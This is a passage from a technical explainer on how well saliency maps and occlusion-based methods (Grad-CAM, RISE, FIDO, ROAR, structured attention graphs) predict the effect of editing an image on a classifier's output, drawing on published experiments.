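| Fall in the logit when the sign turns blue | 5 | 1 |
| Fall in the logit when it becomes a triangle | 1 | 5 |

The two heatmaps are identical because step 3 adds the feature maps together. Before that step, the calculation keeps colour and shape separate. Looking at each weighted feature map individually might help, but a real layer can have hundreds of them, and many don't match any named property. A signed gradient map at least has separate values for red, green and blue, whereas a heatmap has one value per cell.

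### What else the heatmap leaves out

In the bus example, the load bed in the bottom right cell is evidence against "bus". Covering it would probably raise the bus logit, but the heatmap shows zero there, just as it does for the empty bottom left cell. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these are likely to belong to other classes. Without this step, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the object and were worse at locating it. Removing negative values therefore helps locate objects but discards information about label flips, which also depend on the evidence for the rival class.

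They also describe a version that reverses the sign of the derivatives. It marks the places whose removal should make the classifier more confident. In the example, it gives 1.2 to the bottom right cell and zero to the others. They call this a counterfactual explanation, although it is a heatmap, not an altered photograph. A user who computes both versions can at least tell the evidence for a class from the evidence against it.

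The cells are also large. The last convolutional layer of VGG has a 14 by 14 grid of cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 crop. A small printed marker can share its cell with part of a lung. Enlarging the grid produces smooth outlines that make the heatmap look more precise than it is. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the heatmap by a Guided Backpropagation map, but that detail is only as trustworthy as the second map.

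Heatmaps for two classes can look alike when the evidence for both comes from the same object. Grad-CAM separates a cat from a dog sitting beside it, but the evidence for "bus" and "truck" comes from a single vehicle. Both heatmaps may cover the whole vehicle, and if the software scales each to its own maximum, the viewer can't see which class has more support at any point. Computing a heatmap for the difference between the two logits helps, and Grad-CAM allows this because it works with any differentiable output.

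A heatmap also doesn't show how high the score is. Selvaraju and colleagues made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a dog and a cat, after which VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the heatmap for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, which is useful for locating dogs. But it makes edits harder to predict, because a heatmap can look reasonable even when the classifier gives the class almost no probability.

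### Randomisation tests

The effect of an edit depends on what the network has learned, so a map that would look the same for an untrained network can't predict it. This is a real risk. An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any classifier, and its output looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They proposed two tests:

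- Replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and check whether the map changes.
- Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a network until it has memorised the wrong labels, and compare its maps with those of a properly trained network.

The researchers ran the first test on Inception v3 and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing, and the second on the smaller networks. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Integrated gradients had mixed results. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed values dropped to zero almost at once. A viewer could therefore mistake a map from a randomised network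 for a valid one.

Grad-CAM's pass was also only partial. The tests used several measures of similarity, including SSIM, which compares the visual structure of two images. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) later disputed the tests themselves. Yona and Greenfeld point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. Even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, so similar maps from the trained and random networks don't prove that the method ignores the model. They built tasks with two objects per image, only one of which determined the label. In one task, an espresso might appear beside a baboon, and the correct answer was "espresso". Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. In the examples shown,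 Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They prove that pure noise gets very low SSIM values, so a noisy method can pass the test because of its noise. They also show that randomising the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, and an accurate map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry signals past the random weights, and the logits after randomisation stayed clearly correlated with the original ones.

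When they covered patches of images with a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation matched the effects of the edit much better than plain gradients or integrated gradients did, despite doing worse in the randomisation test. The test is therefore unsuitable for ranking methods by how well they predict edits. Failing it is still a reason to check a method on the classifier in question, but a map can pass by changing with the model even if it changes incorrectly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the test on a transformer that produces its own maps. The maps changed a great deal, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Binder and colleagues' argument about noise gives reason to doubt this.

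### Removing one part of a bird

The direct way to test a heatmap is to edit the image and compare the change in the classifier's score with the heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues did this by masking patches of 2,510 photographs. The average rank correlation with the change in score was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM was the better predictor but still a weak one, and the masks themselves may have affected the scores.

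Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided this problem in *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-drawn birds. Each of its 50 species has a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The software can draw a bird with any one of these parts missing, without leaving a grey square. The training images also included birds with missing parts, so such birds were not new to the classifiers.

For each of 500 test images, they added up the map's values within each part, removed the parts one at a time and recorded the fall in the logit. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists and rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. The table converts their scores back to average correlations:

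| Map | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Relevance propagation for transformers | – | – | 0.48 |
| Attention Rollout | – | – | 0.52 |

Grad-CAM gave a moderately good order on VGG16 but almost no useful order on ResNet-50, although both networks classified at least 99 per cent of the birds correctly. The difference is probably too large to come from random variation in training. When Hesse and colleagues retrained the networks and tested two other methods, these correlations changed by no more than about 0.06. A user therefore can't assume that a heatmap method that worked on one network will work on another.

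The heatmaps were better at picking out a group of important parts than at ranking them. Hesse and colleagues chose an importance cut-off that balanced missed parts against false ones, then removed every part above it. With Grad-CAM, the label changed for 93 per cent of the images on VGG16, 69 per cent on ResNet-50 and 68 per cent on the transformer. As a rough control, they removed only the parts below the cut-off, and the label stayed the same for 97, 74 and 67 per cent. On VGG16, the heatmap predicted label changes well, at least when the edit removed every part it marked as important.

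They also tested whether the maps for two classes differ in the right way. For each bird, they chose two other species that shared different pairs of parts with it, and checked whether each species' map gave more weight to the pair that species shared with the bird. Guessing would be right half the time. Grad-CAM was right 93 per cent of the time on VGG16 and 78 per cent on ResNet-50, but only 48 per cent on the transformer. Relevance propagation for transformers reached 95 per cent. Attention Rollout, which had a better rank correlation, produces the same map for every class, so it can't be tested this way.

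The 2026 breast-scan experiment by Poolpol and colleagues also gave mixed results for Grad-CAM on a transformer, depending on how they removed the patches. FunnyBirds didn't include vision-language classifiers, which match images with written labels, and its results may not carry over to them. It also tested only the removal of parts, so a high correlation there doesn't show that the heatmap would predict the effect of painting the beak another colour.

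### Cues that nobody suspects

The buyer of a medical classifier may not know that a printed marker affects its output. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps reveal such a cue. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class in each training set, so that the networks could learn to use it as a shortcut.

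They confirmed the shortcut by adding the cue to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the class associated with the cue. They called the network spurious if more than 85 per cent switched, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every cue and class.

They then computed maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that marks only the cue. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high. They did not use Grad-CAM.

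| Maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map and the ideal map, for images with the cue | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Spurious and normal networks' maps, for images without the cue | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |

The maps often marked the tag but hardly ever marked the blur. One would expect a region heatmap to miss a blurred background, because the blur has no outline of its own and changes a property of a large area.

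The second row applies to a user who has no images with the cue. High similarity in this row means the spurious network's maps look normal. Guided Backpropagation had the highest similarity, from 0.64 to 0.75 in the tag experiment. The other three methods ranged from 0.32 to 0.42, so their maps differed between the networks. But a buyer usually has no normal network for comparison.

False alarms were also common. When the researchers showed tagged images to normal networks, which didn't use the tag, the maps' match with the tag still ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the normal networks (0.76) than in the spurious ones (0.71), so a highlighted tag there was no evidence of a shortcut.

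Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The median rating for the spurious classifier was 4 without an explanation. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. The maps seem to have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier.

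*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply from the same year, argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues after all and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task.

### When the user already suspects a cue

Heatmaps are more useful when the user suspects a visible cue, such as a watermark in one corner. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on images that contain the cue, for the class it accompanies. If "horse" photographs in the training set often carried the watermark, the user should look at the "horse" heatmap of a watermarked photograph. The map's coarse cells matter little if the corner is otherwise empty. If the planned edit removes the whole watermark, it also matters little that the map shows a location rather than a specific property of the image there.

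A bright corner is a reason to test the edit, but because of the false alarms, it doesn't reliably predict the result. The user can paint out the watermark and compare the effect with that of a control edit in another corner. The user can also add the watermark to photographs of other animals and count how many the classifier then labels "horse", as Adebayo and colleagues did with their tags.

In one successful case, Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It was right on only 82 per cent of a more balanced test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the classifier was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, which together suggested that it was relying on gender. The heatmaps alone could also have pointed to age, hair length or many other properties. The researchers found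 that 78 per cent of the doctors in the training images were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, the retrained classifier was right 90 per cent of the time.

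## Testing a map by covering parts of the image

A user who suspects that a watermark affects the classifier's output can paint it out and compare the result with a control edit. Perturbation-based explanations repeat this test across the whole image, so the user doesn't need to suspect a particular region first. Unlike most of the maps discussed so far, they record real changes in the classifier's output. But the size of those changes depends on what covers the region and how much of the rest of the image stays visible.

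### Occlusion, RISE and learned masks

In occlusion, the procedure Zeiler and Fergus used, a grey square covers one part of the image at a time. The user chooses the square's size, colour and step size, then records how far the class score falls at each position. On a 224-pixel crop, a 16-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 27 positions in each direction, which requires 729 runs of the classifier. Each recorded fall measures the effect of one edit, and it becomes a prediction only when the user plans a different edit, such as a larger square, another colour or two squares at once.

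RISE covers many regions at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, designed it for classifiers that users can run but not look inside. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe the procedure:

1. Make a coarse grid and drop each cell at random with probability *p*.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, which softens the edges of the cells, and shift it by a random amount.
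3. Multiply the image by this mask, so that the dropped areas go to zero, and run the classifier.
4. Repeat with many masks. A pixel's score is the average output over all masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each.

The soft edges give smooth maps, according to the survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025). If we ignore them, a pixel's score *a* is simply the average output when that pixel is visible. This is not yet the effect of covering it, because even a patch of empty sky gets a high score if the classifier is usually confident. The user also needs *E*, the average output over all masks. If *c* is the average output when the pixel is covered, then *E* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pc*, so the average effect of covering the pixel is

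*a* − *c* = (*a* − *E*)/*p*

With *a* = 0.6, *E* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.5, the average fall is 0.2. This average is taken over images that already have about half their area covered, so covering the region around the same pixel in the intact photograph may have a different effect.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a mask instead of drawing masks at random. The mask gives each cell a number from 1 (keep) to 0 (replace completely), and a program adjusts these numbers to minimise

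class score of the masked image + λ₁ × amount covered + λ₂ × roughness of the mask

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) ran a version with a 14 by 14 grid and λ₁ = 0.01. Apart from any effect on roughness, completely covering one more cell is then worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than 0.01. The search chooses the whole region at once, so it can find parts that matter only in combination. But it needs gradients, which an online service may not provide.

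The search can also look for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, compared this search with deletion and saw more stray marks in the maps from deletion. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because a small odd pattern that raises the score of any of ImageNet's 999 other classes will lower the original one, much as an adversarial perturbation does. Raising the score of one particular class is harder, so a search that has to keep the score high is less likely to succeed through such patterns.

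### What to put in the gap

All of these methods need replacement content, and each choice resembles a different real edit.

| Replacement | What the classifier sees | Real edit it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | A flat block with hard edges | A sticker or censor bar |
| Random noise | Speckle that few photographs contain | Almost none |
| Blur | The old colours and rough shapes | A privacy blur |
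| Generated content | Something that fits the surroundings | Retouching |

Chang and colleagues object to the first three because they produce images unlike the classifier's training data. They used a generative model that looks at the visible part of the photograph and draws plausible content for the rest. Their method, FIDO, works as follows:

1. Give every pixel a probability of staying visible, starting at 0.5.
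2. Draw a batch of masks from these probabilities and let the generator fill the gaps.
3. Run the classifier on the filled images and compute the class score plus a penalty for the size of the region.
4. Adjust the probabilities to improve the result, and repeat for 300 batches.

The final probabilities form the map. One image took about a minute on a single graphics processor.

The generated fill changes the answer because it changes the question. A black block tests how the classifier responds to a black block. FIDO estimates what the classifier would say if it could not see the region and had to allow for everything that might plausibly be there:

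P(class | visible part) = Σ P(fill | visible part) × P(class | visible part and fill)

Suppose we cover the windows of a bus. In eight samples out of ten, the generator draws windows again, since buses usually have them, and the probability of "bus" stays at 0.9. In the other two, it draws plain panels, and the probability drops to 0.4. The average is 0.8, a fall of only 0.1, but an edit that replaces the windows with panels should cause a fall of 0.5. Generated content therefore understates the effect of removing a part that can be predicted from its surroundings. A user who has a specific edit in mind should insert the content of that edit instead.

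To check the fills, Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs. A ResNet gave the correct class a higher probability when one of the two strongest generators filled the gaps than when mean colour, blur or noise did. They then replaced pixels in 1,533 photographs in the order each map ranked them. FIDO with a strong generator lowered the score with the fewest pixels. This test may have favoured it because the same generator supplied the replacements. However, maps made with two other fills that depend on the surroundings also beat those made with mean colour, blur or noise.

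The resulting regions are small and don't outline objects well. A box drawn around the highlighted pixels missed the labelled object in 57 per cent of ImageNet validation images, compared with 42 per cent for Grad-CAM and 47 per cent for a fixed box in the centre of every image. Chang and colleagues consider this a poor test, because a map can mark useful context instead of the object. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, their map marked the net around the fish. They acknowledge that the quality of the generator limits the method, and they expected the method to improve as generators did.

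### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues measured how badly the replacements that take less computation can mislead. They use the term "missingness bias" for when the classifier responds to the replacement content instead of to what remains of the image. They compared ResNet-50, a convnet, with ViT-S, a small transformer, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

Jain and colleagues painted the patches black for ResNet-50. ViT-S turns each patch into a separate list of numbers, called a token, before its layers exchange information between patches, so they could delete the tokens and leave no black squares. This isn't possible with convnets like ResNet-50 because their filters slide over an unbroken grid.

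With half the patches blacked out, ResNet-50's labels were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These labels make sense for an image full of black squares, but they are unrelated to the photograph. Once the squares covered a quarter of the image, most of ResNet-50's new labels were irrelevant to the original content. The label changed quickly even when the researchers first covered the patches that a gradient map scored lowest. ViT-S usually kept its label or switched to a related class.

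Replacing black with the average colour, a random colour or noise made little difference. Blur reduced the bias without removing it. People could still roughly recognise photographs that were blurred all over, so blurring a region doesn't fully remove it. ViT-S was much less biased than ResNet-50 when both received black patches, so part of its advantage comes from the network itself and not from deleting tokens.

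The bias also affects maps built by covering parts of the image. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours, and the top patches for any two colours agreed barely more often than random choices would. They then covered the top patches in the order given by ResNet-50's own LIME map, a second ResNet-50's map, ViT-S's map or a random map. All four orders changed ResNet-50's labels about equally fast. Learned masks in the style of Fong and Vedaldi also did no better than random. When they deleted tokens from ViT-S instead, following its own map changed the labels fastest.

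One of their experiments resembles an edit that people often want to make. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the classifier still listed the same other objects. In each photograph, they removed the rectangle marked around each person, except where it overlapped another object's rectangle. Painting these areas black changed ResNet-50's list more than deleting the corresponding tokens changed the transformer's. A developer who tests with black rectangles could wrongly conclude that the classifier needs to see a dog's owner to recognise the dog, when the black rectangle caused the change.

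Whether this is a bias depends on the planned edit. Someone who plans to put a black sticker on the bus needs to know how the classifier responds to a black patch. But that response can mislead them if they treat it as the effect of the covered part being absent.

### Deletion, insertion and retraining

Researchers also cover parts of the image to score maps made by other methods. For the deletion score, they cover regions one after another, starting with the most highlighted, plot the class score as they go, and take the area under the curve. For the insertion score, they do the same while restoring the regions in the same order to a covered or blurred image. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. *Less is More* (2025) still uses both scores for recent models that match images with text.

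Suppose a map ranks four regions of the bus. Covering them in that order lowers the probability of "bus" from 1.0 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.30. Another map's order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, for an area of 0.55, so the first map scores better. Only the first step in each sequence shows the effect of editing one region of the intact photograph, because every later step starts from an image that already has covered regions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) warns that the output may change merely because the training data contained no such images.

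ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tries to solve this by getting a network used to the gaps. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed these steps:

1. Compute a map for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30 per cent, in all images.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
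4. Repeat with other percentages, training five times for each.

If accuracy drops sharply, the map had found pixels that carry information about the class; otherwise, the remaining pixels were enough to classify the images. In the 2021 paper's test on CIFAR-10, accuracy held until about 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed using integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP, but it fell much earlier with Grad-CAM.

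Part of Grad-CAM's success may come from its smoothness. Smoothing the maps from the same paper's own method improved their ROAR results to Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurry maps consistently do better on ROAR, probably because a retrained network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't infer a missing block. The shape of the gap can also reveal the class, since removing exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole.

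The more basic objection to using ROAR to predict the effects of edits is that, like DiffROAR, it tests a retrained network. Jain and colleagues point out that a finding about the retrained network may not hold for the original. The retrained network can learn to use evidence that the original ignored.

### Single deletions on a network that has seen gaps

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, came closer to the question about edits. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches, set one patch at a time to zero and recorded how far the logit fell. They then added up the map's scores within each patch and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the drops in the logit. Before the test, they trained the network for another 30 epochs (passes through the training set) with one random patch missing from half the images.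 Because the missing patches were random, their positions revealed nothing about the class. They used the same retrained ResNet-50 to test 19 of the 23 methods; the other four need different networks.

This extra training changed the network only slightly. ResNet-50's accuracy on whole images rose from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent, and its confidence in the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. But the network became much more tolerant of gaps. When the researchers removed the most damaging patch from each image, the original network's accuracy fell by 34 percentage points and the adjusted network's by 23. Up to a third of the original network's loss of accuracy may therefore have come from the unfamiliar gap, although the extra training may also have taught the network to rely less on any one patch.

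The table compares this test with two others on ResNet-50. The first column shows results from removing patches cumulatively, and the middle column shows results from the same single deletions on the original network. When comparing the cumulative test with the other two, only the order within each column is meaningful.

| Map | Cumulative deletion | Single deletion, original network | Single deletion, adjusted network |
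|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated gradients, random baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |

RISE does far better than integrated gradients on cumulative deletion but worse on single deletion. This is probably because RISE averages over images with many parts covered, while single deletion removes one patch from an otherwise complete image. The single-deletion results are therefore more relevant to a user who plans to edit one region.

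Even the best of these correlations is low. With 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so their maps barely helped predict which patch would matter most. Taking absolute values of the scores lowered the correlation for integrated gradients with a random baseline from 0.255 to 0.125, so the signs were useful. The maps were also less accurate for deeper networks and for the transformer ViT-B/16 than for VGG-16.

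BagNet-33 was a clear exception, with a correlation of 0.797. This network scores small pieces of the image separately and combines the results, which limits how much the pieces can interact. This design makes it less accurate than ResNet-50, at 68.4 per cent against 76.9.

The drops in output that Hesse and colleagues used as the correct answers form an occlusion map with 16 squares. Anyone who can run the classifier 17 times, once on the original image and once with each patch removed, can measure these drops directly without any of the 23 methods. The test also doesn't measure the effect of removing two patches together, a limit that Hesse and colleagues acknowledge.

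### Do classifiers keep using a cue after its removal?

*Inference Dynamics* describes an experiment that removes visual cues inside an image classifier. According to its subtitle, classifiers keep using cues after they are removed. If this were also true of cues removed from the image, covering a region would be a poor test of its influence, but the experiment did not test that.

The test uses a photograph that contains a cue, such as the water behind a bird, and a matched copy without it. The network processes both. At one layer, the researchers replace the original's cells at the cue's location with the corresponding cells from the copy, then run the remaining layers. Suppose the logit is 8 for the original and 5 for the copy, a drop of 3. If replacing the cells at an early layer lowers the original's logit to 5.3, it produces 2.7 of that drop, or 90 per cent. If replacing them at a late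 layer lowers the logit only to 7.6, it produces 13 per cent.

The researchers tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on two datasets with planted shortcuts, one of birds and one of cars. In 86 to 93 per cent of cases, overwriting eventually stopped working and remained ineffective over several consecutive layers. The median point at which it stopped working was 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other cells, so replacing the cells at its original location no longer removed it.

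An edit to the image acts before the first layer, so the cue never enters the network. The study kept only cues whose removal from the image lowered the logit by at least a set amount. It gives no evidence that a classifier still uses a watermark after someone paints it out. It does suggest that anyone removing patches inside a network should do so at the start, as Jain and colleagues did with their tokens.

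### Two regions that back each other up or depend on each other

Covering one region at a time can mislead even when the replacement content is perfect. Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 1 or 0 for "bus" based only on the windows and the wheels. One version of the classifier gives a 1 if either part is visible, while another requires both.

| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
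|---|---|---|
| Fall after covering the windows | 0 | 1 |
| Fall after covering the wheels | 0 | 1 |
| Fall after covering both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each part | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RISE score of each part, with *p* = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Smallest region to cover for a score of 0 | Both parts | Either part |
| Smallest region to keep for a score of 1 | Either part | Both parts |

A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score across the two possible orders of restoring the parts. If either part is enough, the first one restored adds 1 and the second adds 0. If both are needed, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each part averages 0.5 in both cases, so a user who sees 0.5 for the windows can't tell whether covering them will leave the score at 1 or reduce it to 0.

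The raw RISE scores do differ. The windows score 1 when either part is enough, but 0.5 when both are needed, because the wheels are also visible only half the time. Many programs remove this difference by scaling each map to its own maximum. Converting the scores into average effects also removes it, because (1 − 0.75)/0.5 and (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 both equal 0.5.

Users can tell whether either part is enough for the classifier or both are needed by learning both a deletion mask and a preservation mask. If either part is enough, the deletion mask has to cover both parts, while the preservation mask keeps only one. If both are needed, the deletion mask covers only one, while the preservation mask has to keep both. One mask alone can mislead, because when selecting either part would satisfy the search, it selects only one and leaves the other dark.

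Covering regions only one at a time could mislead the buyer of a medical classifier. If the hospital's marker appears in two corners of a scan and either copy is enough to sway the diagnosis, covering one has no effect, and a supplier could present this as proof that the marker doesn't matter. Covering both reveals its influence. Four runs show whether any two regions interact: the original image, each region covered alone, and both covered. The drop in the classifier's score from covering both, minus the sum of the two separate drops, is 0 if the regions act independently. For a score that is either 0 or 1, the result is 1 when either region is enough to produce a score of 1, and −1 when both are needed. Checking all 45 pairs among ten regions takes 56 runs, including the original and the single coverings.

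### Structured attention graphs

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for such combinations in real photographs. They divided each image in the ImageNet validation set into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and searched for minimal sufficient regions. A region is sufficient if VGG's confidence stays at or above 90 per cent of its original value when the patches outside the region are painted black. It is minimal if removing any of its patches brings the confidence below that threshold.

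There are more than 8 billion ways to choose 10 patches out of 49, too many to test, so Shitole and colleagues used a beam search. It starts with the patches that score highest on a saliency map, treating each as its own set. It then adds one more patch to each set, runs the classifier on the results and keeps only the best few sets, up to 15 in the widest search. It repeats this until a set passes the threshold.

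For about 80 per cent of the images, 10 patches or fewer were enough to keep the classifier confident. Ten patches cover a fifth of the picture. When Grad-CAM or I-GOS, a method that learns a mask with the help of integrated gradients, chose the patches, 10 were enough for only about half the images. So a heatmap often misses a small region that would have been enough.

Some images also had several sufficient regions, while a substantial share had only one. The exact proportions are unclear because two of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.9 regions per image when regions cannot overlap, but their own breakdown finds only one such region in 79 per cent of the images. The average rises to 4.5 when any two regions may share one patch. Results for ResNet-50 were similar, with slightly lower averages.

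When an image has several minimal sufficient regions, covering one of them may leave the classifier's confidence almost unchanged. Shitole and colleagues designed the structured attention graph to show this to users. The graph has up to three of these regions at the top, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each region are versions of it with one patch removed, then two, and so on, each shown with the classifier's measured confidence. A branch stops once the confidence falls below 40 per cent.

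One graph shows why VGG labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". When a fence and its reflection were both visible, VGG's confidence in the label was above 83 per cent. With only the fence visible, it was 52 per cent, and the reflection alone was not enough to produce the label. A heatmap could have marked both places, but it couldn't have shown how covering one of them would change the confidence.

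Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 60 engineering students, randomly divided into three groups. Each student answered ten questions about ten photographs. Each question showed two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and the student predicted which copy would give the classifier more confidence in the original class. Students first answered without an explanation, and their scores were close to chance. They then answered again with a graph, an I-GOS map or a Grad-CAM map.

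| Explanation | Average correct out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| I-GOS | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Guessing would give 5, so the two saliency maps hardly helped. The graph's advantage over each of them was far too large to be due to chance. Students with graphs took longer to answer, but they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while the other groups were about equally confident either way.

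The students with graphs had an important advantage because they could see the classifier's measured confidence for covered versions of the photograph in the question, while the students with heatmaps had no measured outputs. The two copies in the question were new to the students, but clicking on one highlighted every part of the graph that shared patches with it. A student could then find the most similar covered versions and compare their confidence values.

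A follow-up with 40 more students supports this reading. Students scored significantly lower when they couldn't click, and also when they could click but saw only the regions at the top of the graph, without the versions below. Even without clicking, they scored higher with the full graph than with either saliency map. The measured results for smaller and smaller sets of patches evidently helped, as did an easy way to look them up.

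The study is therefore good evidence that people predict the effect of covering a region better when they can see what similar coverings did, but much weaker evidence that they understood the classifier well enough to predict its output for a repainted bus or a different photograph. A fairer comparison would give the Grad-CAM group the same measured outputs in a plain list and would include edits unlike those in the graph.

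Anyone who can compute a graph can also run the classifier on the image with the planned parts covered. Building a graph with the widest search also took 38 seconds per image, compared with about 4 for Grad-CAM. The graphs are most useful to people who receive an explanation but can't run the classifier themselves.

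## Finding an edit that changes the prediction

A person whose photograph has been rejected by an automated check wants to know which edit to make, not what a planned edit would do. They can use a signed saliency map as a guide, lightening the pixels with positive scores and darkening those with negative ones. Alternatively, a program can search for an altered image that the classifier accepts.

### Using the map as an instruction

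Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, use a simple photograph check to show where such instructions fail. Van Erven had been trying to get a Dutch railway travel card and couldn't work out why the system rejected his picture. The check in their example takes the average brightness of the person and of the background, squares the difference, and accepts the picture if the result reaches a threshold.

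Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the background is at 0.5 and the threshold is 0.04. The check then accepts people who differ from the background by at least 0.2, so their brightness must be at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. The applicant can change their own brightness in the picture by up to 0.2, for instance with different clothes or lighting.

| Person's brightness | Squared difference after lightening by 0.2 | Squared difference after darkening by 0.2 | Useful advice |
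|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.0484 (accepted) | 0.0324 (rejected) | Lighten |
| 0.50 | 0.0400 (accepted) | 0.0400 (accepted) | Either |
| 0.48 | 0.0324 (rejected) | 0.0484 (accepted) | Darken |

The first and last photographs look almost the same, but the applicant needs opposite advice for each. If a map gives a single score, that score must be positive just above 0.5 and negative just below. To be useful, it has to jump between the two, because a score that changed gradually would be zero at 0.5, which would mean advising the applicant to do nothing although either change would work.

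The gradient of this check is +0.04 at 0.52 and −0.04 at 0.48, so it points the right way for both photographs, but at 0.50 it is zero. Fokkema and colleagues found the same problem when they ran several methods on grey-scale versions of a user icon. For one rejected picture, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave every pixel a score of zero. SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score. Lightening or darkening the whole picture doesn't change its contrast, so none of these maps would have helped the applicant.

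Their theorem generalises the example. They call a method recourse sensitive if its map points towards a change that is within the user's reach and achieves the user's goal, whenever such a change exists. They call it robust if a small change to the input never makes the map jump. For any limit on the size of the user's change, they prove that there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. The theorem has three main conditions:

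- Whether the user is satisfied depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.
- There is some output that leaves the user dissatisfied, and another that would satisfy them.
- The space of possible inputs contains a straight line longer than the permitted change, and the user is free to move along it.

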